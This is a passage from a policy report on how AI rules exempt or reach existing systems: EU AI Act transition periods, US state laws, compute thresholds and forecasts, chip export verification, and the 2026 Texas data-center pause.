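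The EDPB and EDPS raised similar objections in their joint opinion of January 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus*, they pointed out that postponing the rules would leave more high-risk systems exempt. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that they had already objected to exempting existing systems in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

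National governments focused much more on the temporary relief for generative systems than on the permanent exemption. The Commission had proposed giving older generative systems six months, until February 2027, to start marking their output. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects responses from 21 countries. Poland called the six months a red line, because unmarked fakes could influence elections and fact-checkers could use the marks to find fakes. Austria, Belgium, Greece and Spain also opposed the extra time, and Austria argued that companies had already had long enough. Germany wanted to give systems for purely industrial use until August 2027. Poland offered a compromise of three months, with no penalties until February, and the final law allows four months.

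Only Spain proposed a change to the paragraph on older high-risk systems. It argued that exempting those systems until they were significantly changed left them "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", and it wanted all of them to comply by 2 August 2030, the same deadline as systems for public authorities. Spain called this highly desirable but not a red line. Under its proposal, a hiring system launched just before the cut-off would have had 32 months to comply. The other governments did not adopt the proposal, and the exemption stayed open-ended.

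#### The case for the delay

The European Commission defended the delay in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It explained that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and that several countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules or the bodies to assess products. Applying the rules on time, it argued, would have meant higher costs and more confusion. It estimated that the whole package of amendments, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

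This is a good reason to postpone the duties but a weaker one to move the cut-off. The EU could have kept the old cut-off of 2 August 2026 and given companies that launched systems after that date until December 2027 to comply. The original Act treated regulated products this way, setting the cut-off a year before their rules began.

A company that launched during that period could answer that, without standards, it would have had to guess what to build and might have had to rebuild it later. Shavell's argument for exemptions partly supports this answer. Replacing the data behind a finished system can be expensive, and much of the benefit may already be lost. But keeping records of the system's decisions, or having a trained person check them, costs about the same for an old system as for a new one. An exemption limited to design features that are expensive to change would have addressed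 most of the company's objection.

It is also hard to argue that the companies relied on the old law. The Act became law in August 2024 and listed hiring, education and credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so anyone who launched a system for one of these uses in 2026 knew which duties were coming, if not the detailed standards.

The Commission did not publish an impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as technical. It also stated that they "do not affect the scope of the regulated AI systems". The categories stay the same, since hiring software is high-risk under both versions, but the amendments change which individual systems must comply. A high-risk system launched in 2027 would have had to comply under the original Act, and may now never have to. An impact assessment could have estimated the number of such systems, which is what lawmakers most needed to know to judge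 Spain's proposal.

The size of the exemption will depend heavily on how the Commission defines a significant change. Most exempt software could come under the Act within a few years if the definition is broad, but Caroli's hiring system could stay outside it indefinitely if the definition is narrow.

### California, New York and China

Other laws avoid a long transitional article through their choice of what triggers each duty. A duty triggered by releasing a model does not cover models released before the law took effect, while a duty that applies whenever a company runs a model covers both old and new ones.

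California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying a model means making it available to others. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so a developer that released a model in November 2025 does not owe a report for it unless it deploys a substantially modified version.

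The law's other main duties have no such limit. A large developer must have a published safety framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", a phrase that does not exclude models from 2025. Developers must also report a critical safety incident involving any of their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If somebody stole the weights of the November 2025 model and people died as a result, the developer would have to report it, as it would for a new model. But the developer would never have had to publish its test results for that model, so outsiders would have less to compare the incident with.

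New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will work in much the same way. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety protocol and meet several other conditions "before deploying a frontier model". Taken literally, that could not apply to a model already on the market. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's. Large developers must have a framework that covers all their frontier models, and must report on new or substantially modified ones. Developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, including one that involves an older model.

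Unlike the EU, which sets a deadline for general-purpose models, neither state sets a date by which developers must go back and report on their earlier models. But the states' continuing duties began for older models on the same day as for new ones, while the EU delays them by two years for models from before August 2025.

China, like the EU, has rules on marking AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that provide generation services must add a hidden label to each file's metadata, the information that travels with a file but that viewers do not normally see. In many cases they must also add a visible label.

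The labelling duty applies whenever a service generates content, regardless of the service's age. An image generator from 2023 and one launched on the day the duty took effect had to start labelling at the same time. All providers had nearly six months' notice, which served as a transitional period without favouring those already on the market.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Does it reach earlier releases? |
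|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Placing on the market, or a significant change after the cut-off | Not otherwise, except systems for public authorities by August 2030 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Placing on the market | Yes, from August 2027 |
| EU, marking of synthetic content | Providing a generative system | Yes, from December 2026 |
| California and New York, transparency reports | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | No |
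| California and New York, frameworks and incident reports | Having a frontier model, or an incident involving one | Yes |
| China, labelling | Generating content | Yes, since September 2025 |

Even the Chinese rule does not fully cover existing stock, in this case content made before September 2025. Providers do not have to find and label old images, but online platforms must check uploaded files for labels. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI generation, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic. A platform can therefore label an old image years after its creation, if someone posts it and the platform detects those signs.

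## Compute and capability thresholds set above what exists

A law can exempt existing AI models without setting a cut-off date if it applies only to models trained with more compute than any developer has yet used. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the largest models at the time, took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about a fifth of the threshold. The requirement therefore probably covered no model that existed when Biden signed the order.

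The EU set its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, names GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra as existing models above that line. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) count four such models by the end of 2023 and 24 a year later.

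The AI developer Cohere complained in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that probably no existing model met either threshold. On these estimates, that was true of the US threshold but not the EU's. But developers seldom publish their training compute, and when Epoch AI infers it from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4 estimate were off by that much, the model would still be below the US threshold, but it could also be just below the EU's.

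Unlike a grandfather clause, a threshold also exempts new models that fall below it, so there is no limit on the number of exempt models. But it treats identical models the same whatever their release dates, so a developer can't gain an exemption by launching early.

New models can soon pass a threshold set above all existing ones, as happened with the US figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates exceeded that figure. The order also covered planned training, so it may have required reports before any such release. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, but at least one released model, and probably more, had already exceeded it when the law took effect in January 2026.

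### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it would go into training released models. They divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for all models released by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

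| End of | Above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When they used the method to estimate past counts, its ranges included the actual count for every year from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those years.

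Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar forecast of about 30 models above $10^{26}$ by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030, it forecast 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

Epoch AI's list of models above $10^{25}$ has 33 entries, plus 22 models that may or may not belong on it. The newest entries are from mid-2025, so the count is about what Kumar and Manning forecast, with medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Only two of the 33 have a numerical estimate above $10^{26}$: Grok-3, at $4.6 \times 10^{26}$, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at $1.5 \times 10^{26}$. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks it could be as low as $5 \times 10^{25}$.

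A list that stops in mid-2025 can't test the forecasts for 2026. The best later evidence is less precise. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 models over the whole year, which is at least compatible with that report.

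None of these figures is a count of regulated models. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company built R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count them separately. Some models on the list may also never go on sale in the EU.

### Whether to raise the EU threshold

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down.

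France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned about the technology's risks, also supported revising the threshold, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

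Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would exempt most of the existing models that the original threshold covered. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, 23 would fall below the new threshold, including GPT-4 and two models from the French company Mistral, at $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the change would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24.

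Setting thresholds above existing models could let the Commission's staff spend more time on the largest models. If several years of use have shown that models like GPT-4 pose little systemic risk, reviewing them takes time away from models that nobody understands yet. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

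Heim and Koessler (2024) accept this argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they also give a reason to lower the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall each year.

Which argument is stronger depends on what the threshold is for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using it to look for dangers that no model has posed before. Regulators would test every model larger than GPT-4 and raise the threshold again if the next generation proved harmless. This works well until a test finds a danger. Regulators would then want to find every model with the same dangerous ability, but a rising threshold would miss smaller models that develop it later. The article deliberately does not address that stage.

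The Commission has moved slowly. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre published six studies on compute thresholds and other subjects, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission, in an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 it still hadn't committed to updating the threshold.

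Companies already have a limited way to object. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and can argue in the same notice that its model does not pose systemic risk. By applying this procedure generously, the Commission could exempt harmless older models one at a time. This would take more work than raising the threshold, but it would keep the current threshold for new models that reach dangerous abilities with modest compute.

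### Four developers under three rules

A regulator could set the threshold at a fixed number, or tie it to the largest model at the time or to each developer's own earlier models. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much the choice matters.

Four developers each train one model a year:

| Developer | This year (FLOP) | Next year (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
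| A | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $6 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.2-fold |
| B | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $8 \times 10^{26}$ | 4-fold |
| C | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 6.7-fold |
| D | None | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | New |

A regulator has 600 days of reviewers' time next year and divides it equally among the models that its rule covers.

| Rule for next year's models | Covered | Left out | Days per model |
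|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: above $10^{26}$ FLOP | A, B, C, D | None | 150 |
| Relative: at least half of the year's largest run | A, B | C, D | 300 |
| Growth-only: more than twice the developer's own last run | B, C, D | A | 200 |

The fixed threshold treats models of the same size alike, but it leaves reviewers less time for each one. It can also be hard on newcomers. If compliance costs $6 million per model, A pays $1 million for every $10^{26}$ FLOP it uses, while D pays $4 million. The rule covers only new models, so the ones A and B trained this year go unreviewed even though both exceed the threshold.

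The relative threshold is $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP next year. Reviewers get twice as long for each model, and the two models they examine account for 80% of all training compute. C and D can grow without review until they get closer to the leaders.

The drawback is that a model's status depends on how much compute rivals use. If B trained with $1.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP instead of $8 \times 10^{26}$, the threshold would rise to $7 \times 10^{26}$ and A's model would escape review without having changed. The threshold also moves with time, so a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would be above it this year and below it next year without becoming any safer.

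A developer also can't know the year's largest run in advance. Kumar and Manning avoid this problem by using, for each three-month period, the largest model that existed at the start. They also consider wider bands than half. If the rule covered everything within a factor of ten of A's current model, the line would be $5 \times 10^{25}$ and all four developers would be above it next year. With a factor of about 3.2, the line would be $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and only D would be below it, narrowly.

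For the factor of ten, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that much more easily than around a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses another moving definition, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

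The growth-only rule exempts A from review, although A has the second-largest model of the year. A's free level is $10^{27}$ FLOP, so it could add another $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP without review, more than C and D use together. Reviewers spend 400 of their 600 days on C and D. D cannot train anything without review because its free level is twice its baseline, and its baseline is zero.

A minimum base, like the $100 million the Federal Reserve gave banks in 1979, would help D. With a minimum base of $10^{26}$ FLOP, C and D could each use $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP freely. Both would stay within that limit, so only B would be covered.

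This rule makes sense in some circumstances. If reviewers had already studied A's current model closely, they might learn little from one that is 20% larger, and a developer whose training runs quadruple in a year may well face problems it has never handled before. But exempting the existing stock gives nobody a reason to do that earlier review. Developers would also have a reason to expand before the base year ended, as with the growth penalties on banks.

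### How a fixed amount of compute ages

A's 20% growth in compute also understates how much its model would improve. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better ways to use data, so the same training compute produces a more capable model each year. If these improvements have the effect of doubling the available compute every $h$ months, then an amount $C$ used $t$ months from now is worth

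$$C \times 2^{t/h}$$

in today's terms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a doubling time of nine months. The uncertainty is large: for language models, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues put it anywhere from about 5 to 14 months.

| Doubling time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 147-fold |
| 9 months | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.9-fold |

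If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, A's next run of $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a year from now, would be equivalent to $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP today, three times its current run. If it doubles every 14 months, the equivalent would be about $1.1 \times 10^{27}$. In both cases A's effective compute would more than double, but under the growth-only rule this would count as an increase of a fifth.

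The EU's threshold has aged in the same way. At the nine-month rate, $10^{25}$ FLOP in late 2026 achieves as much as $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ did in late 2023. A model that just meets the EU threshold today would therefore be comparable to one that exceeded the US threshold when Biden signed his order. Across the full range of rates, the late-2023 equivalent is between $5.9 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.5 \times 10^{27}$. That range is too wide for the Commission to derive a new threshold from, and it describes general performance, not danger.

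Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run add to this. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

Using more compute per answer may matter even more. *Beyond Training* suggests that it could cut the training compute needed for an ability from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{24}$, though this is an illustration rather than a measured average. The paper draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, so their similar figure is not independent evidence. The gains overlap, so multiplying them together would greatly exaggerate the total.

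A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and too few at the same time. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) expect this sort of failure unless the law includes a way to update its numbers. They point out that the final version of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, allowed its definitions to be adjusted only for inflation. They recommend regular reviews, with a clause limiting what regulators can change, so that companies can plan ahead.

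### Judging a model by the risk it adds

A capability threshold does not become outdated in this way, because a test measures what a model can do regardless of how much compute went into it. The main difficulty is cost. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups and mostly confirm that small models are harmless. It proposes using compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what restrictions to impose.

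A capability threshold can also exempt every existing model. In late 2024, Transformer held that chatbots gave would-be bioweapon makers little more help than a web search did. On that view, a rule for models that substantially help an amateur would have covered no chatbot at the time. Unlike an exemption by date, this one could end for an old model without any change to its weights, if someone retested it with better tools or prompts and its score rose above the threshold.

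Some developers have set their standards relative to what is already available. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's Code of Practice is a similar comparison.

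Arnold and Bernardo suggest a general exemption for open-weight models. Regulators could lift it if they had evidence that such models materially increase the risk in a specific category and could show that milder restrictions were not enough.

The reasoning behind these comparisons is sound for a single decision. The harm a release causes is the harm that happens with it minus the harm that would have happened without it. If a criminal can already use an equally capable model, keeping a new one off the market protects nobody and deprives everyone else of a useful product. The older model then serves as the baseline, much as an existing device does in a 510(k) review.

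The trouble, as with a chain of predicates, comes from repeating the decision. Suppose the best available model can complete 10 of 100 hacking tasks, and every developer may release a model that completes up to three more than the best one already out. Five developers that each release three models a year could raise the score to

$$10 + 15 \times 3 = 55$$

within a year. These numbers are invented, but steps of any size add up in the same way, and no developer has broken the rule.

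Regulators could prevent this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the best model on a certain date. In the example, if the total allowance were 15 tasks above that reference, the sixth release would need stricter safeguards or a full review to use its full step. Regulators would have to keep the old test usable for years, which is difficult when developers may train on its questions.

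OpenAI's 2025 conditions dealt with part of the problem. To relax its safeguards, the company had to announce the change, conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition would stop two developers that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other. But the least careful company in the market would still influence how far the others could relax their safeguards.

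The comparison also depends on what counts as available. A model offered only through its developer's website can be withdrawn or given better safeguards, so a copycat may add more risk than its test score suggests. Released weights are more permanent. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 roughly matched the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer that restricts a new hacking ability could argue roughly half a year later that the restriction no longer makes much difference. The argument would be weaker for abilities where open models are further behind.

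### Whether developers will keep old models longer

Older US coal plants stayed open longer because new ones had to meet stricter rules. AI companies replace their models much faster than utilities replace power plants. Five Anthropic models on Epoch AI's list came out between March 2024 and May 2025. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it, although Epoch AI estimates that it took more training compute than GPT-4o.

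A leading developer would seldom delay a new model just because its existing one is exempt. Suppose compliance costs $10 million for each new model, and the new model would earn $5 million a month more than the exempt one it replaces. At an interest rate of 10% a year, delaying the $10 million payment by a month saves the developer about $83,000 but loses it $5 million in earnings.

Rapid turnover gives AI developers less time to recover the cost of compliance than the owner of a power plant, who can spread it over 30 years. A smaller developer's new model might earn an extra $2 million a month for four months before competitors overtake it. If compliance costs more than that $8 million, the developer will skip the release and keep the old model until it has something better. The likely result is fewer minor releases from smaller companies, not decades of delay. A developer might also present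 a new model as an update to an old one if the law treats updates more leniently.

Waiting for approval could burden developers much more than the paperwork. A three-month review would take up most of the four months in which a model was competitive, and people would keep using exempt models in the meantime. A delay as long as the 496-day average for new coal boilers could span several generations of AI models.

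Older models can also stay in use after newer ones overtake them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then quickly brought it back for paying customers after many of them complained. Businesses may keep an older model because it is cheap, or because they have built and tested other software around it. If new models become more expensive to offer, more customers will probably stay with old ones.

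Keeping old models in use longer is less clearly harmful than keeping old coal plants running. Old models may have weaker safeguards, but keeping them could also delay the spread of a more dangerous ability, which may be what the regulator wants. This is all inferred from incentives, which are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Proposals to exempt old models or limit growth

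Several proposals would deliberately exempt existing models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes suggestions to set the initial threshold above the compute used for any deployed system, at $10^{26}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models will exceed $10^{27}$ by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of zero to five. A new law with that threshold would now leave out nearly everything on the market, much as $10^{26}$ did in 2023. This would last only briefly, because they expect 27 models to exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

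People working on one US licensing proposal promised in an online discussion to exempt open-weight models already released. They wanted to stop developers from releasing more powerful ones, and they agreed that nobody could realistically recall the existing models.

Arnold and Bernardo recommend several ways to narrow a law's scope, including full exclusions for some groups, lighter duties for others, and exemptions that a model has to earn. Under the last, a developer could get relief if its model had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk, or if hardly anyone still used it. This is better than an exemption based on age because it depends on evidence about the model. But a few months without observed harm may only mean that nobody has tried to misuse the model, or that nobody noticed. The relief should probably be temporary, which is one of the options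 they list.

Limiting growth itself gained support in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety, and that the EU had put much of this into law in August 2025.

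A slowdown becomes a growth-only rule once companies or governments agree on a starting level and a permitted rate. The choice of starting level would then determine who has to slow down. Suppose the four developers in the earlier example could each do no more than double their own training compute every year. A could go ahead as planned, B would have to cut its planned run in half, C would have to cut its run by 70%, and D could not start. If A and B both grew as fast as the limit allowed, A would always use 2.5 times as much compute as B.

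A common ceiling of $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would restrain only B, which has the largest run, and the others could catch up with A, the current leader. This matters for an antitrust waiver, because an agreement on growth rates among the leading companies could preserve their market shares as well as improve safety. None of these limits would require anyone to withdraw an existing model.

Efficiency gains would also weaken any limit on compute alone. If efficiency doubled every nine months, a developer that doubled its training compute every year would increase its effective compute about fivefold each year. To keep its effective compute from more than doubling each year, it would have to cut its actual training compute by about a fifth annually.

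## Chips, data centers and model weights already in the world

A limit on new training runs leaves existing chips, data centers and finished models in place. How much this matters depends on whether a later rule could still be enforced on them. Enforcement is easiest for data centers, because they can't move and need permits and a great deal of electricity. Owners can ship AI chips abroad, but the chips eventually wear out, and because only a few companies design them, researchers can estimate the total from sales. Anyone who has downloaded published model weights can copy them at almost no cost. The copies never wear out, and nobody knows everyone who has one.

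### A rule for newly exported chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking that chips sent abroad have not been diverted.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, though both chambers still had to vote on it at that point.

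The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement on any covered chip "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" abroad. The final text may differ, though Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill as minimal.

Under this wording, the rule depends on when a chip moves rather than when it was made. A chip already running in a Malaysian data center when the rule starts would be exempt while it stayed there with the same user. If the owner sold it to another Malaysian company, the chip would need the security mechanism. The exemption lapses on sale, like the right of England's private banks to issue notes. This works if sellers report their sales, which smugglers will not do.

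The bill excludes chips inside the United States, whether old or new. It would allow the Commerce Department to verify the location of chips that companies have already exported and to record who uses them. That power appears broad enough to cover older chips, but the department would not have to use it.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the original bill set a deadline of 180 days instead of a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the extra six months make the stock at the cut-off date almost 60% larger.

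### How long chips without the feature would matter

Suppose a broader rule required a security feature in every new AI chip worldwide from December 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing power of all chips sold so far at more than 15 million *H100-equivalents*, or the power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that estimate to January 2026. If the stock doubled every nine months, it would reach about 88 million H100-equivalents by the cut-off date. If it doubled every seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in January, it would reach about 146 million.

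How quickly chips wear out is uncertain. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. If every failure had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year, but engineers can repair some failed chips.

The table assumes that 10% of the exempt computing power disappears each year and uses the exempt-share formula from the start of the report. The last column gives the largest training run that 1% of the surviving exempt chips could complete in 90 days running at 40% of their maximum speed.

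| Years after the cut-off | Exempt share if the total grows 2.5-fold a year | Exempt share if it grows 1.5-fold a year | Exempt stock, in millions of H100-equivalents | Training run on 1% of it (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 88 | $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 1 | 36% | 60% | 79 | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 64 | $2.0 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 5 | 0.6% | 8% | 52 | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |

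After five years of fast growth, the exempt chips would be a negligible share of the total, but 1% of them could still complete a training run more than three times the size of Grok-3's. As long as enough of the old chips worked, the exemption would matter to a regulator worried about a single secret training run, even though it would soon stop mattering to one worried about the average chip.

The 2.5-fold growth rate can't continue for all five years without much more efficient chips. The 15 million H100-equivalents needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder. At the same efficiency, the total in the table's last row would need about 5,700 gigawatts, far more than the world's power plants now produce on average. The slower-growth column is probably the better guide for the later years.

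Fast growth before the cut-off date also makes the exempt stock young. If total computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old on the cut-off date and 84% is less than two years old. If every chip lasted exactly six years, 84% of the exempt computing power would remain after four years and none after six. The exemption could also keep chips in use longer, because some buyers would pay extra for a chip that nobody can track.

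A rule for new exports would not affect chips that smugglers have already moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as an H100 and somebody could connect them, they could match Grok-3's training run in about three months.

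### Adding the feature later

A government could shrink the exempt stock by requiring owners to update old chips. This would be technically possible under the Chip Security Act, because Huizenga's text rules out location checks that require physical changes to the hardware. It allows regular inspections, written confirmation from a trusted company, or signals exchanged between the chip and a server through software or firmware (the basic software built into a device).

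The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds of the message being sent came from at most 500 kilometres away. Even if the signals travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 750 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem closer would require stealing the key.

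In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it later announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for recent chips with willing owners.

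Older chips may lack a well-protected key. When Reuters reported on Nvidia's location software in December 2025, the company planned to start with its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than earlier generations. Unwilling owners are a bigger problem, because someone who has smuggled a chip can refuse the update or disconnect the machine from the internet. Officials can use a missing reply to identify which chips to look for, but they cannot use it to stop anyone from running them, and Huizenga's text does not let the Commerce Department use the bill to require a kill switch. Rehman adds that inspections should be unannounced, because the bill's "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move the evidence.

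Rules on use and maintenance can apply to old equipment without any update. In November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from using clusters of chips that could train advanced models, Eastland reports. A cloud company has to obey such a rule whether its chips are new or five years old. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the Match Act, would require companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to get US permission before servicing restricted machines that customers already own. An earlier version would have banned the servicing outright. Complex machines soon stop working without servicing, so limiting maintenance can shorten the life of the existing stock.

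### The Texas pause on new data centers

In 2026 Texas limited additions to its data centers but left existing ones alone. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data center seeking to connect to the state's main electricity grid before any project moved forward. According to the governor's office (*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026), companies had requested connections for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of the requests were for data centers. Abbott was concerned about electricity, water, public subsidies and the effect on neighbours, not about what the computers would be used for.

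The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It also planned to send questions to projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), which concluded that the order was "not a moratorium". Linklaters noted that data centers already operating were unaffected, and *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) reported the same of projects on other grids.

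A project that generated its own power did not need ERCOT's approval. Abbott partly closed that gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers too. But two campaign groups reported that the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of his order (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The governor's office denied that any permits had been approved.

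The permit pause ended on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and regulators were to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

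The pause prevented much less than 474 gigawatts of construction. Companies can file several requests for one project, and the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the load would never arrive. In September ERCOT considered only 66.4 gigawatts ready to connect without further study. The pause also did not stop one of the state's biggest AI projects from growing. At the largest site in Abilene, Oracle had received six of eight buildings, with a capacity of about 618 megawatts, by 10 September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November.

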